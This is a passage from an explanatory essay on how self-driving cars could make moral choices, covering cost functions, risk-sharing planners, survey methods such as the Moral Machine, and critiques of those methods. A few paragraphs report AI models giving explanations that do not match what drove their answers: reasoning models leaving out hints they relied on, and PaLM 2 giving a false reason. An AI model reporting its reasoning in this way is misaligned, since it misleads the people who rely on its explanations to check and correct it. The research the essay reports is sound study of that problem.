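Purves and his co-authors applied this to driverless cars. They expected the cars' advantage to come from making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, because the cars process more information, react faster and don't get tired. They didn't claim that the cars would be better at avoiding moral mistakes.

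The invented figures below show how this could work out. They count serious crashes over the same distance, sorted by the mistake that caused them.

| Mistake | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 50 | 20 |
| Practical | 30 | 10 |
| Moral | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Here the cars make twice as many moral mistakes as people and still have 30% fewer crashes. They would do worse overall only if they made more than three and a half times as many moral mistakes as people. So cars that make worse moral decisions than people could still make the roads safer, depending on how much worse those decisions are.

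Human drivers also make many moral mistakes. Gogoshin points out that in daily life people usually know what is right but fail to do it, through weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention. Someone who reads a message while driving, for example, knows she shouldn't. Moor asked why people couldn't build robots without such temptations, so that they would be "more like angels than we are". But companies face temptations too, and one that wants more trips per hour can program all its cars to drive impatiently.

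In the objection about right reasons, the sociopathic soldier is assumed to kill the same people that a conscientious soldier would. The example therefore shows at most that a choice can be wrong because of how someone made it, which is the other meaning of "badly".

This is partly why Purves and his co-authors don't call for an absolute ban. They describe their objection as a *pro tanto* reason, one that always counts against using such a machine but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, they consider a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. The objection applies to this mine because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose. They still accept that the new mine would be a moral improvement in one respect, since an ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. They also say autonomous weapons might be justified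 overall if they made significantly fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

For cars, then, the question is how much it matters to act for the right reasons. With the invented figures, keeping human drivers means accepting 30 extra serious crashes so that the driver is someone who can act for moral reasons. That seems like a lot of harm to accept, especially since, as Etzioni and Etzioni note, a person facing a crash may act on reflex without any ethical deliberation.

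Dombrovszki thinks it inconsistent to raise the objection against weapons but not against cars, since cars sometimes make life-or-death decisions too. He is right that the objection also applies to cars, but it is probably weaker there because cars, unlike weapons, aren't built to kill people.

Reasons can still affect what a driver does. The man who stopped because he saw a police car may not stop tomorrow, when nobody is watching. A woman who stops because she doesn't want to hurt anyone will also stop for a person in a carnival costume, even if her driving instructor never mentioned costumes. Her concern for people guides her in situations that nobody prepared her for, and a car without that concern needs another way to handle them. This is the most plausible way a lack of morality could make a car's choices worse. But the worry is about moral judgment, which engineers can test, at least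 in part, by putting someone in a costume on a test track.

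## Can moral judgment be programmed or learned?

In 2014 Goodall proposed that engineers build moral judgment into cars in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on public rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and giving priority to vulnerable people. In the second, a neural network would learn from people's verdicts on crashes and near misses, with the agreed rules limiting what it could do. In the third, the car would explain its choices in plain language, so that people could find and correct its mistakes. He compared this to parents setting limits for a child who is learning to think about right and wrong.

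He combined the methods because he thought each would fail alone. A rule against ever harming anyone, taken literally, forbids hard braking, because it can give passengers whiplash. A network that copies human drivers might learn to push another car into oncoming traffic to protect its own car. A manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers inside a network, and outsiders might need years of crash data to notice.

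The phases have not happened in order. Researchers have built planners that follow explicit moral rules, but there is still no agreement on which numbers to use in those rules. Machine learning is now standard in the industry, but the systems learn mostly from examples of driving rather than from moral judgments. Some driving models can generate explanations of their decisions in English, but it is hard to tell whether those explanations are true.

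### Duties as limits, goals as costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) pointed out that two families of moral theory resemble two tools that control engineers already use. Cost functions weigh goals against each other, as consequentialism does, while hard constraints, such as the one Google's patent places on the gap to a pedestrian, work more like duties.

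Their simplest cost function keeps a car on a chosen path:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from the path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₂ makes the car steer more gently but drift a little further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding a pedestrian a constraint, so that the software considers only paths that miss the pedestrian and uses a cost function to choose among them. They advised against instead adding a term for hitting a pedestrian to the cost function and giving it a huge weight, such as a million. When one weight is far larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Using a weight also obscures the absolute priority of avoiding the pedestrian over steering smoothly.

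Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, and the car still has to do something. The usual solution is a "soft" constraint, which the car meets whenever possible and receives a very large penalty for violating. Gerdes and Thornton gave the largest penalty to hitting pedestrians and cyclists, a smaller one to hitting other vehicles, and the smallest to hitting anything else. They also used penalties for most traffic laws instead of making them absolute, because that is roughly how people treat them.

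In one simulation, a car found its lane blocked. When the lane markings were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, becoming part of the obstacle. It went round when the markings were soft constraints, using the other lane where passing was allowed or the shoulder where that was safer. Engineers have run algorithms of this kind on test vehicles.

The rules mention collisions rather than injuries because a car can usually tell a cyclist from a van but can't predict injuries well. Taken literally, they require a car to hit an oncoming van at high speed rather than brush a pedestrian's elbow at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton thought society might accept some worse outcomes in rare crashes in return for clear priorities. But soft constraints also bring back the instability they were meant to solve, because the order of priority is reliable only if the gaps between the penalties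 are very large, and such gaps make the calculation unstable.

### Sharing out the risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) describes a program from the Technical University of Munich that tries to estimate injuries. The program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for each person nearby. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative, and follows the remaining path that scores best.

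As in Goodall's formula, risk is probability times harm, with harm here on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash records and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes the person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 15 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The planner leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

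It then combines four principles:

J(risk) = w(B) J(B) + w(E) J(E) + w(M) J(M) − w(B) J(R)

- J(B) is the average risk to everyone involved.
- J(E) is the average difference between any two people's risks, so it penalises inequality.
- J(M) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J(R) reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

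The w's are weights. The planner normally adds costs for discomfort and delay, but in an emergency it considers only risk.

The principles can conflict. Suppose a car can either squeeze past a cyclist or pull out wide and pass close to an empty parked lorry. Nobody has broken a rule, so J(R) is zero.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average risk | Difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
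| Squeeze past | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.6 |
| Pull out wide | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.8 |

Squeezing past has the lower average risk and the milder worst case, while pulling out wide spreads the risk more equally. If all the weights and the exponent γ are 1, squeezing past scores 0.609 and pulling out 0.806, so the car squeezes past. The worst case determines this result because its harm is much larger than any of the risks. If γ is 30, the worst case nearly disappears from the sum, and squeezing past scores 0.0090 and pulling out 0.0075, so the car pulls out. Like the discount factor in Roff's model, the exponent determines who bears more of the risk.

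Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes against a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one, and pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The crash results were less clear, since there were few crashes and the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The other road users in the simulation never reacted to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle.

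The researchers used equal weights as an example and left the real ones, along with the maximum acceptable risk, for society to decide.

### Learning from votes

One way to get the weights is to ask people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The car would use a vote based on these answers only after every technical and legal way of deciding had failed.

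They described each outcome by 23 features, such as how many women, children or dogs would die, and gave each voter a set of weights β for those features. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β · (x − z) is the difference between the voter's scores for the two outcomes, and Φ turns it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A car can't consult over a million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car picks the outcome that scores highest on the average weights. They also proved that, given a single model of this type, most common voting rules would choose the same winner.

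Averaging the voters' models can give a different result from a vote among them. Suppose one voter strongly prefers x, with a difference of 3, and two voters mildly prefer z, with a difference of −1 each. The average is positive, so the car chooses x. But in a vote among the three models, x gets 44% support and z wins. In 3,000 test cases, Noothigattu and colleagues found that averaging agreed with a simulated vote of the full set of models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

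These figures measure how closely the shortcut matches the vote, not whether the voters were right or whether the models represent those voters well. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a separate test with invented voters, the system found the right winner 84% of the time when each voter had answered 30 questions, and 92% when each had answered 100. The researchers also questioned whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and noted that the dilemmas included no probabilities or degrees of injury. So the system can't yet help in the case of the cyclist and the parked lorry, where nobody is certain to be hurt.

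Some of the researchers later used the same approach to help a Pittsburgh charity distribute donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered about 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Voting may work better when the voters know the problem well, but few people have experience deciding how a car should crash.

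### Learning from feedback

A newer project applies the method companies use to make chatbots give answers people like. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) describes a program that would take over from a car's ordinary software when braking can't prevent a collision, and choose between keeping straight, swerving left and swerving right.

People first compared pairs of choices and said which was more ethical. A reward model then learned to give each choice a score R that fitted their answers:

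P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Finally, the program practised on the training cases and adjusted itself to earn more reward. The learned score made up 70% of the reward, and built-in safety rules made up the rest.

The test used 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians stood in each direction, and involved no driving, even in simulation. Only two people, both from a college population, supplied the feedback. In the "utilitarian" version, the correct answer was to hit the fewest pedestrians. The program trained on human feedback got 42.5% of the test cases right. Without the feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since one pass through the 40 test cases can't produce 90.3%.

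Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program had faithfully learned ethics as people practise it. The results could also be explained by accidental patterns in the raters' answers. After training on human feedback, the program never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why it would favour right over left. The researchers' own analysis also found that the reward model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned such accidental patterns.

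The researchers also tested a "Kantian" version, in which the correct answer was always to keep straight. The program learned this perfectly, but a program that ignored the scene would have done just as well. They treated this version as a check that the training worked, not as evidence of moral learning.

### Learning to avoid rare harm

Programs that learn by trial and error have trouble learning to avoid serious harm because it is rare. Careless and careful driving usually have the same result, so the program gets little feedback that distinguishes them.

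Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, dealt with this in two ways. They kept harm separate from ordinary driving goals such as speed and progress. The program had to earn as much reward as it could while keeping its total risk cost D below a limit η. During training it maximised

reward − λ (D − η)

where λ rises automatically while the program is over the limit, so ignoring the risk becomes more and more expensive. The risk cost uses three of the Munich planner's principles: average risk, equality and the worst case. The researchers also stored the program's experiences and replayed the surprising ones more often, including the rare moments of high risk.

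The researchers trained the program on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities, and tested it in simulation on 75 others. At the strictest risk limit, its average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a program trained only on ordinary driving goals. Without the extra replay, the score was 0.165. A selfish version, which tried to limit only its own risk, scored 0.099 for others. The ethical version also put itself at less risk than the selfish one, 0.029 against 0.041, possibly because a car that keeps out of other people's way is less likely to be hit. But the scores varied a lot between scenes, so the gap between those two versions is weak evidence.

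The program received accurate information about everyone around it, which a real car doesn't always have. People also set the values. In the reward for ordinary driving, Li and Okhrin deducted 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road, though hardly anyone would say that leaving the road is as bad as running somebody over. The separate risk cost partly makes up for this, but somebody chose its limit too.

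### Responding to people's reasons

The programs described so far turn moral considerations into a penalty or a reward. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor that watches an ordinary planner and separately scores, from 0 to 1, how well the car respects each person's reasons. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses into the wrong lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds stuck behind the bicycle. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must look for a new path and may temporarily lower the penalty for crossing the line.

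In the only scene simulated, the car with the ordinary planner followed a cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the car briefly used the other lane after 11.5 seconds to spare the driver a longer wait, and finished in 18 seconds.

An engineer can see from the scores why the car changed its plan, which is harder with a single total. But the supervisor only detects that somebody has a complaint and, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't resolve conflicts between people's reasons. Here the driver's impatience was enough to make the car reconsider a traffic rule, and using the same 0.7 threshold for everyone treats that impatience as just as urgent as the cyclist's safety.

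### What companies say their cars do

None of these systems is known to control a robotaxi. Companies describe their own software in more general terms and usually talk about safety rather than ethics.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, says its products use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules it published in 2017. The rules define, for example, how much distance a car must keep so that it can stop even if the vehicle in front brakes hard. A car that always follows them should never cause a crash. Somebody still has to decide how hard the vehicle in front might brake, and a more cautious assumption means larger gaps and slower traffic.

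Tesla relies much more on learning. It introduced version 12 of its driver-assistance software around the start of 2024, and said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. This is close to Goodall's second phase without the first, though Tesla can choose which drivers the network learns to imitate.

Waymo's 2025 account of its AI describes a network that reacts quickly to sensor data and a slower model, trained on images and language, that handles scenes requiring more general knowledge. One such scene is a burning vehicle, where driving past is a bad idea even if the next lane is clear. A separate layer checks the paths that the networks propose. The burning vehicle resembles the fire hose lying across a street, so at least one company says it is working on the kind of judgment that sceptics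 think machines lack. But outsiders can't inspect the software to see how it weighs a passenger against a pedestrian.

### What language models say about dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave each of four language models up to 50,000 written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Like most people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. But their preferences were often much stronger. People only slightly favour pedestrians over passengers and women over men, whereas three of the four models heavily favoured both groups.

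Google's PaLM 2 chose to save the smaller group slightly more often than the larger one. When Takemoto asked it why, it often gave the false explanation that fewer people would die. It gave the same explanation when the groups were the same size.

Those models are now very old. A much larger test, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covered 75 versions of newer ones. For each version it measured nine preferences, such as young over old and more lives over fewer, and calculated their combined distance D from the human average. With S as the model's size, the result was roughly

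D ∝ S^−0.10

The moral judgments of a model ten times as large are about 21% closer to people's, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size explained only about half of the variation in distance, and Takemoto had to use outside estimates of the commercial models' sizes.

LaCroix's objection that such scores measure only agreement with popular opinion also applies here. The website's users tended to spare people of higher social status. A model that ignored status would match their choices less closely, though many philosophers would say its choices were better.

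Other researchers have asked people to rate the models' moral reasoning directly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an action was right or wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without saying that a machine had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous than the human ones. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. The 900 participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

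These ratings show that the advice reads well, which is partly a matter of style. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models' advice was consistent, and the models did worse. They were less likely than people to recommend acting rather than doing nothing. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite. Sound judgment about whether to stop shouldn't depend on whether someone asks "Should I stop?" or "Should I keep going?" The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

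### From good answers to good driving

The models often identify what matters in written dilemmas they have never seen, which is evidence against the claim that moral judgment needs fully explicit rules.

But a written dilemma includes facts that a real car can only estimate, and it makes clear that there is something to decide. A car whose model answers every question about fire hoses correctly could still drive over one if nothing prompts the model to consider whether it should.

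Time is another problem. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time, more than twice its braking distance. Slow reasoning is more useful for questions that can wait a little, such as whether firefighters have closed the road or whether a man waving his arms wants the car to stop.

Finally, a language model can give the right answer to a moral question without making a car do the right thing. Its answer affects the car only if engineers connect it to the steering and brakes, and they then have to test how the car drives rather than what the model answers.

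### Cars that give reasons

Some companies have built driving models that also produce language. In 2024 the British company Wayve tested one, LINGO-2, on public roads. It controls the car and outputs comments on its driving in English, for example that it is slowing down for a pedestrian. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes out a short chain of reasoning before it chooses a path. In a test car this took about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

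This resembles Goodall's third phase, except that he wanted engineers to extract rules from the network, so that the explanation would describe how the network had reached its decision. He worried that without such an explanation, nobody could fix a mistake and be sure it wouldn't happen again. A model that has learned to produce sentences about driving may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what the car did.

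An AI model's answer or explanation can sound plausible without showing what the answer was based on. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models that answer questions about road scenes. When the researchers degraded or removed the pictures, the models often still gave plausible answers, apparently based on the wording of the question and general knowledge of traffic. Outside driving, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

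When Wayve introduced LINGO-2, it acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the model's explanations matched its decisions. Nvidia rewarded its own model during training when the planned path agreed with the reasoning, and reported that this improved consistency by 37%. That should prevent a car from saying that it will yield and then driving on. But a car that says it is slowing for a pedestrian, and does slow, is consistent even if it was reacting to a shadow. To find out what caused the car to slow, engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the pedestrian and see whether it still slows down.

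## What do people want the car to do, and do they accept a machine choosing?

The Munich researchers who built an ethical planner left its most important numbers for society to decide. Psychologists had already begun asking people what they would choose, mostly in imaginary crashes where someone has to die.

### A good car for other people to buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016, reports six online surveys. The participants were 1,928 Americans who each earned 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small fees.

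In one survey, 182 people considered a self-driving car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise deaths. Participants therefore expected cars to be less willing to sacrifice their passengers than they thought was right, whereas headlines in 2014 had warned of cars too willing to kill their owners.

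Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, of 451 people, average approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved. Robohub's readers had also mostly opposed swerving when the choice was between one passenger and one child.

The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else, in some cases a family member. Even with a family member in the car, people on average rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make that sacrifice, the median was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

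Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by choosing selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do. For example, in an invented town, everyone owns one self-driving car and rides in it alone. Each year, each car has a one-in-a-million chance of having to kill either its owner or ten pedestrians. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

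| | Other people's cars protect their passengers | Other people's cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Her car protects her | 10 | 0 |
| Her car minimises deaths | 11 | 1 |

Each buyer is slightly safer in a car that protects her, whatever the others buy. But if they all buy that car, each faces a risk of 10 in a million instead of 1 in a million.

A government could solve the problem by requiring all cars to minimise deaths. Participants disliked this idea, though less for software than for human drivers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

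Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-driving cars would kill 100 if everyone used them, and the law would reduce that to 95. If half of all drivers switch without the law, 550 people die each year. If the law lowers that share to a fifth, 819 die. Survey ratings are a poor guide to what people will buy, though, and the researchers warned that opinions at the start of a new public issue might not last.

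Robotaxis also change the problem, because their passengers don't buy the car or choose its software. Passengers could still avoid a company whose cars might sacrifice them, but a company that decides for its whole fleet has reasons to care about pedestrians that may not apply to a private buyer.

The participants' answers may be consistent rather than hypocritical. Someone can think it admirable to die for ten strangers without thinking that anyone has a duty to do it. The 76% said that the sacrifice was *more moral* but were reluctant to make it compulsory, and both answers fit this view. If that is what they meant, the surveys don't show that most people think a car must sacrifice its passenger.

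In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a virtual car and choose which computer-generated people to hit, sometimes with the option of sacrificing themselves. Participants generally spared as many people as possible, and the other factors tested had limited influence. The simulation is closer to driving than a questionnaire is, but participants who sacrificed themselves were in no real danger.

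### The Moral Machine

An ordinary survey can vary only a few features of a crash at a time. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore joined a larger team that launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In each picture, a car with failed brakes could stay on course or swerve, and each option would kill a different group of one to five characters. The 20 kinds of character included babies, executives, homeless people and pets. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and visitors to the website clicked on the outcome they preferred in each.

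The dilemmas varied nine things:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Several of these usually changed at once, so a single answer revealed little. For example, someone who saved two girls from a car heading for an old man might have cared about age, sex or numbers. With millions of randomly generated dilemmas, the researchers could separate these influences. They measured each one as a difference in probability:

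effect of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

The result was 0.49. The car always spared one group and killed the other, so visitors saved the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, averaged over everything else in the scene.

Visitors' three strongest preferences were to save the young, to save humans over pets and to save more lives over fewer. The characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. They had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

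To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. They found three clusters:

| Cluster | Where | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Human lives counted for more against pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Many Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
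| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, fit people and high status |

Visitors from countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, and those from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The researchers didn't claim to know what caused these patterns. Across the whole sample, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people all leaned the same way on every question, though to different degrees.

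The visitors were volunteers who had found a website about fatal car crashes and wanted to take part. According to the methods summary published with *The Moral Machine experiment*, about 586,000 of them gave details about themselves. Only 27% of these were women, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. A sample of millions has almost no random error, but its size doesn't correct for who chose to take part.

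To check whether the makeup of the US sample had skewed the results, the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. The preferences kept almost the same order and direction, which suggests that imbalances in age, sex, income and education made little difference. But the researchers couldn't correct for traits they hadn't measured, such as enjoyment of moral puzzles, which might also affect people's answers.

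### Would people rather the car ignored who they are?

The Moral Machine had no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced some of its results. They asked 2,352 people how cars should be programmed, using samples chosen to resemble the populations of Britain and the United States. About half had to choose which group to save, as on the website. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

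The people who had to choose one group over the other gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors. For instance, 87.7% saved women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

In their published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The options that favoured one group mentioned killing the other, while the equal option didn't mention killing. They suggested imagining the equal option as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is just as accurate and much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this and run another study, with 843 Americans, in which they worded the equal option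 as the car deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. But Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

They also had unpublished data of their own. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should count, and the middle of each slider meant equal treatment. The replies of 585,531 people can be set beside the other two methods:

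| Question | Choices on the website | Sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer? | Strongly more | Strongly more | More |
| Young or old? | Strongly young | Strongly young | Equal |
| Crossing legally or illegally? | Strongly legal | Strongly legal | Equal in one study; 53.1% legal in the other |
| Women or men? | Weakly women | Equal | Equal |
| High or low status? | High status | Equal | Equal |

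The website set each slider's starting position according to its estimate of the visitor's earlier choices, so someone who had saved children would find the age slider already set towards children. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but the starting positions may still have influenced them.

All three methods found that people want to save more lives. The preference for high-status people disappeared when people could reject it, and Awad and colleagues accepted that the website's scenarios might have captured a bias that visitors wouldn't want in a real car. They still disagree with Bigman and Gray about age, and it isn't clear which method better reflects what people think. Perhaps many people have no settled view about whether a car should weigh a child's life against a pensioner's, and form one when asked.

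Equal treatment is also easier for a designer, because a car that ignores age doesn't have to guess it from a blurred image. Germany's ethics commission had already ruled out weighing personal features.

### Is a popular answer a moral one?

Some critics thought the Moral Machine was a mistake however its researchers worded the questions. In a 2020 article called "The Immoral Machine", the British philosopher John Harris accused the researchers of making reckless assumptions about morality, the law and what cars can do. On his reading, they meant to program cars to follow the public's preferences and treat the public's agreement as permission for the cars to kill. Harris argued that a survey can't give that permission. Even if most people in a town would rather a car hit a homeless man than an executive, the homeless man still has a moral claim not to be killed, and the law still protects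 him.

Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main basis for ethical policy, and that governments needn't favour the young just because visitors did, so Harris's description of their aim is somewhat unfair. But they also wrote that ethicists' solutions would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars. This is a claim about what the public will accept, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about what is right, especially when they look forward, at the end of the paper, to machines that unerringly follow our moral preferences.

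The questions about social status drew particular criticism. Even some of the website's own researchers had doubts about using profession when they designed their voting system. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine that the website had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. Bigman and Gray thought the same applied to the personal features the website did include.

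The questions are defensible as psychology. Researchers can't discover that people are biased about status unless they ask about it, and knowing about the bias might help engineers who train software on human choices. The questions are much harder to defend as a public consultation on how to program a car, because a consultation suggests that any of the answers on offer might become policy.

### Do people object to a machine choosing at all?

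All these studies assumed that the car would decide, and asked how it should. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people wanted a machine to make such decisions at all. They ran nine studies with participants in the United States and Canada, again recruited through Mechanical Turk.

In the driving study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the others read that an autonomous computer program would. They then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings from this study and several others.

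| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to operate on a child, who then recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist (successful and failed strikes together) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

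Participants in the parole study also rated how much of a mind the decision-maker had. Bigman and Gray distinguished agency, the ability to think and plan, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave a human committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and gave the computer 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience. In most of the studies, both ratings helped to explain statistically why people found the machine less acceptable. So the participants seem to hold something like the second and third steps of the argument about driving, that moral decisions require a mind and that machines don't have a complete one.

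This kind of statistical explanation doesn't prove that the perceived lack of mind causes the aversion, since people who already dislike a machine might also rate its mind lower. Bigman and Gray tried changing how the machine seemed by having 240 people listen to a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. The expressive version raised the rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed acceptance. The researchers suggested that an emotional computer might also seem creepy, which could have cancelled out the benefit. Feelings may also matter less to people than the other studies implied. In the operation that succeeded, perceived agency, but not perceived experience, helped to explain the aversion.

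In the case where the operation succeeded, the machine made the same decision as the doctor and the child recovered in both versions, but participants still thought it less acceptable for the machine to decide. Their objection therefore can't rest entirely on a belief that machines choose worse. It may support the claim that machines decide badly in the other sense, which concerns how they make the decision. The participants apparently felt about the computer much as Purves and his co-authors expected readers to feel about the sociopathic soldier.

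But an intuition isn't right just because many people share it. Bigman and Gray likened the aversion to machines making moral decisions to the aversion to vaccines, which can shape policy even when it is misplaced. They also acknowledged that people might dislike letting machines make other kinds of decisions, since they didn't test non-moral ones.

### What makes a machine more acceptable

People were more willing to let a computer advise than decide. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about a child's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. This arrangement would be hard to copy in a robotaxi, which has no human driver to advise and often has less than a second to act.

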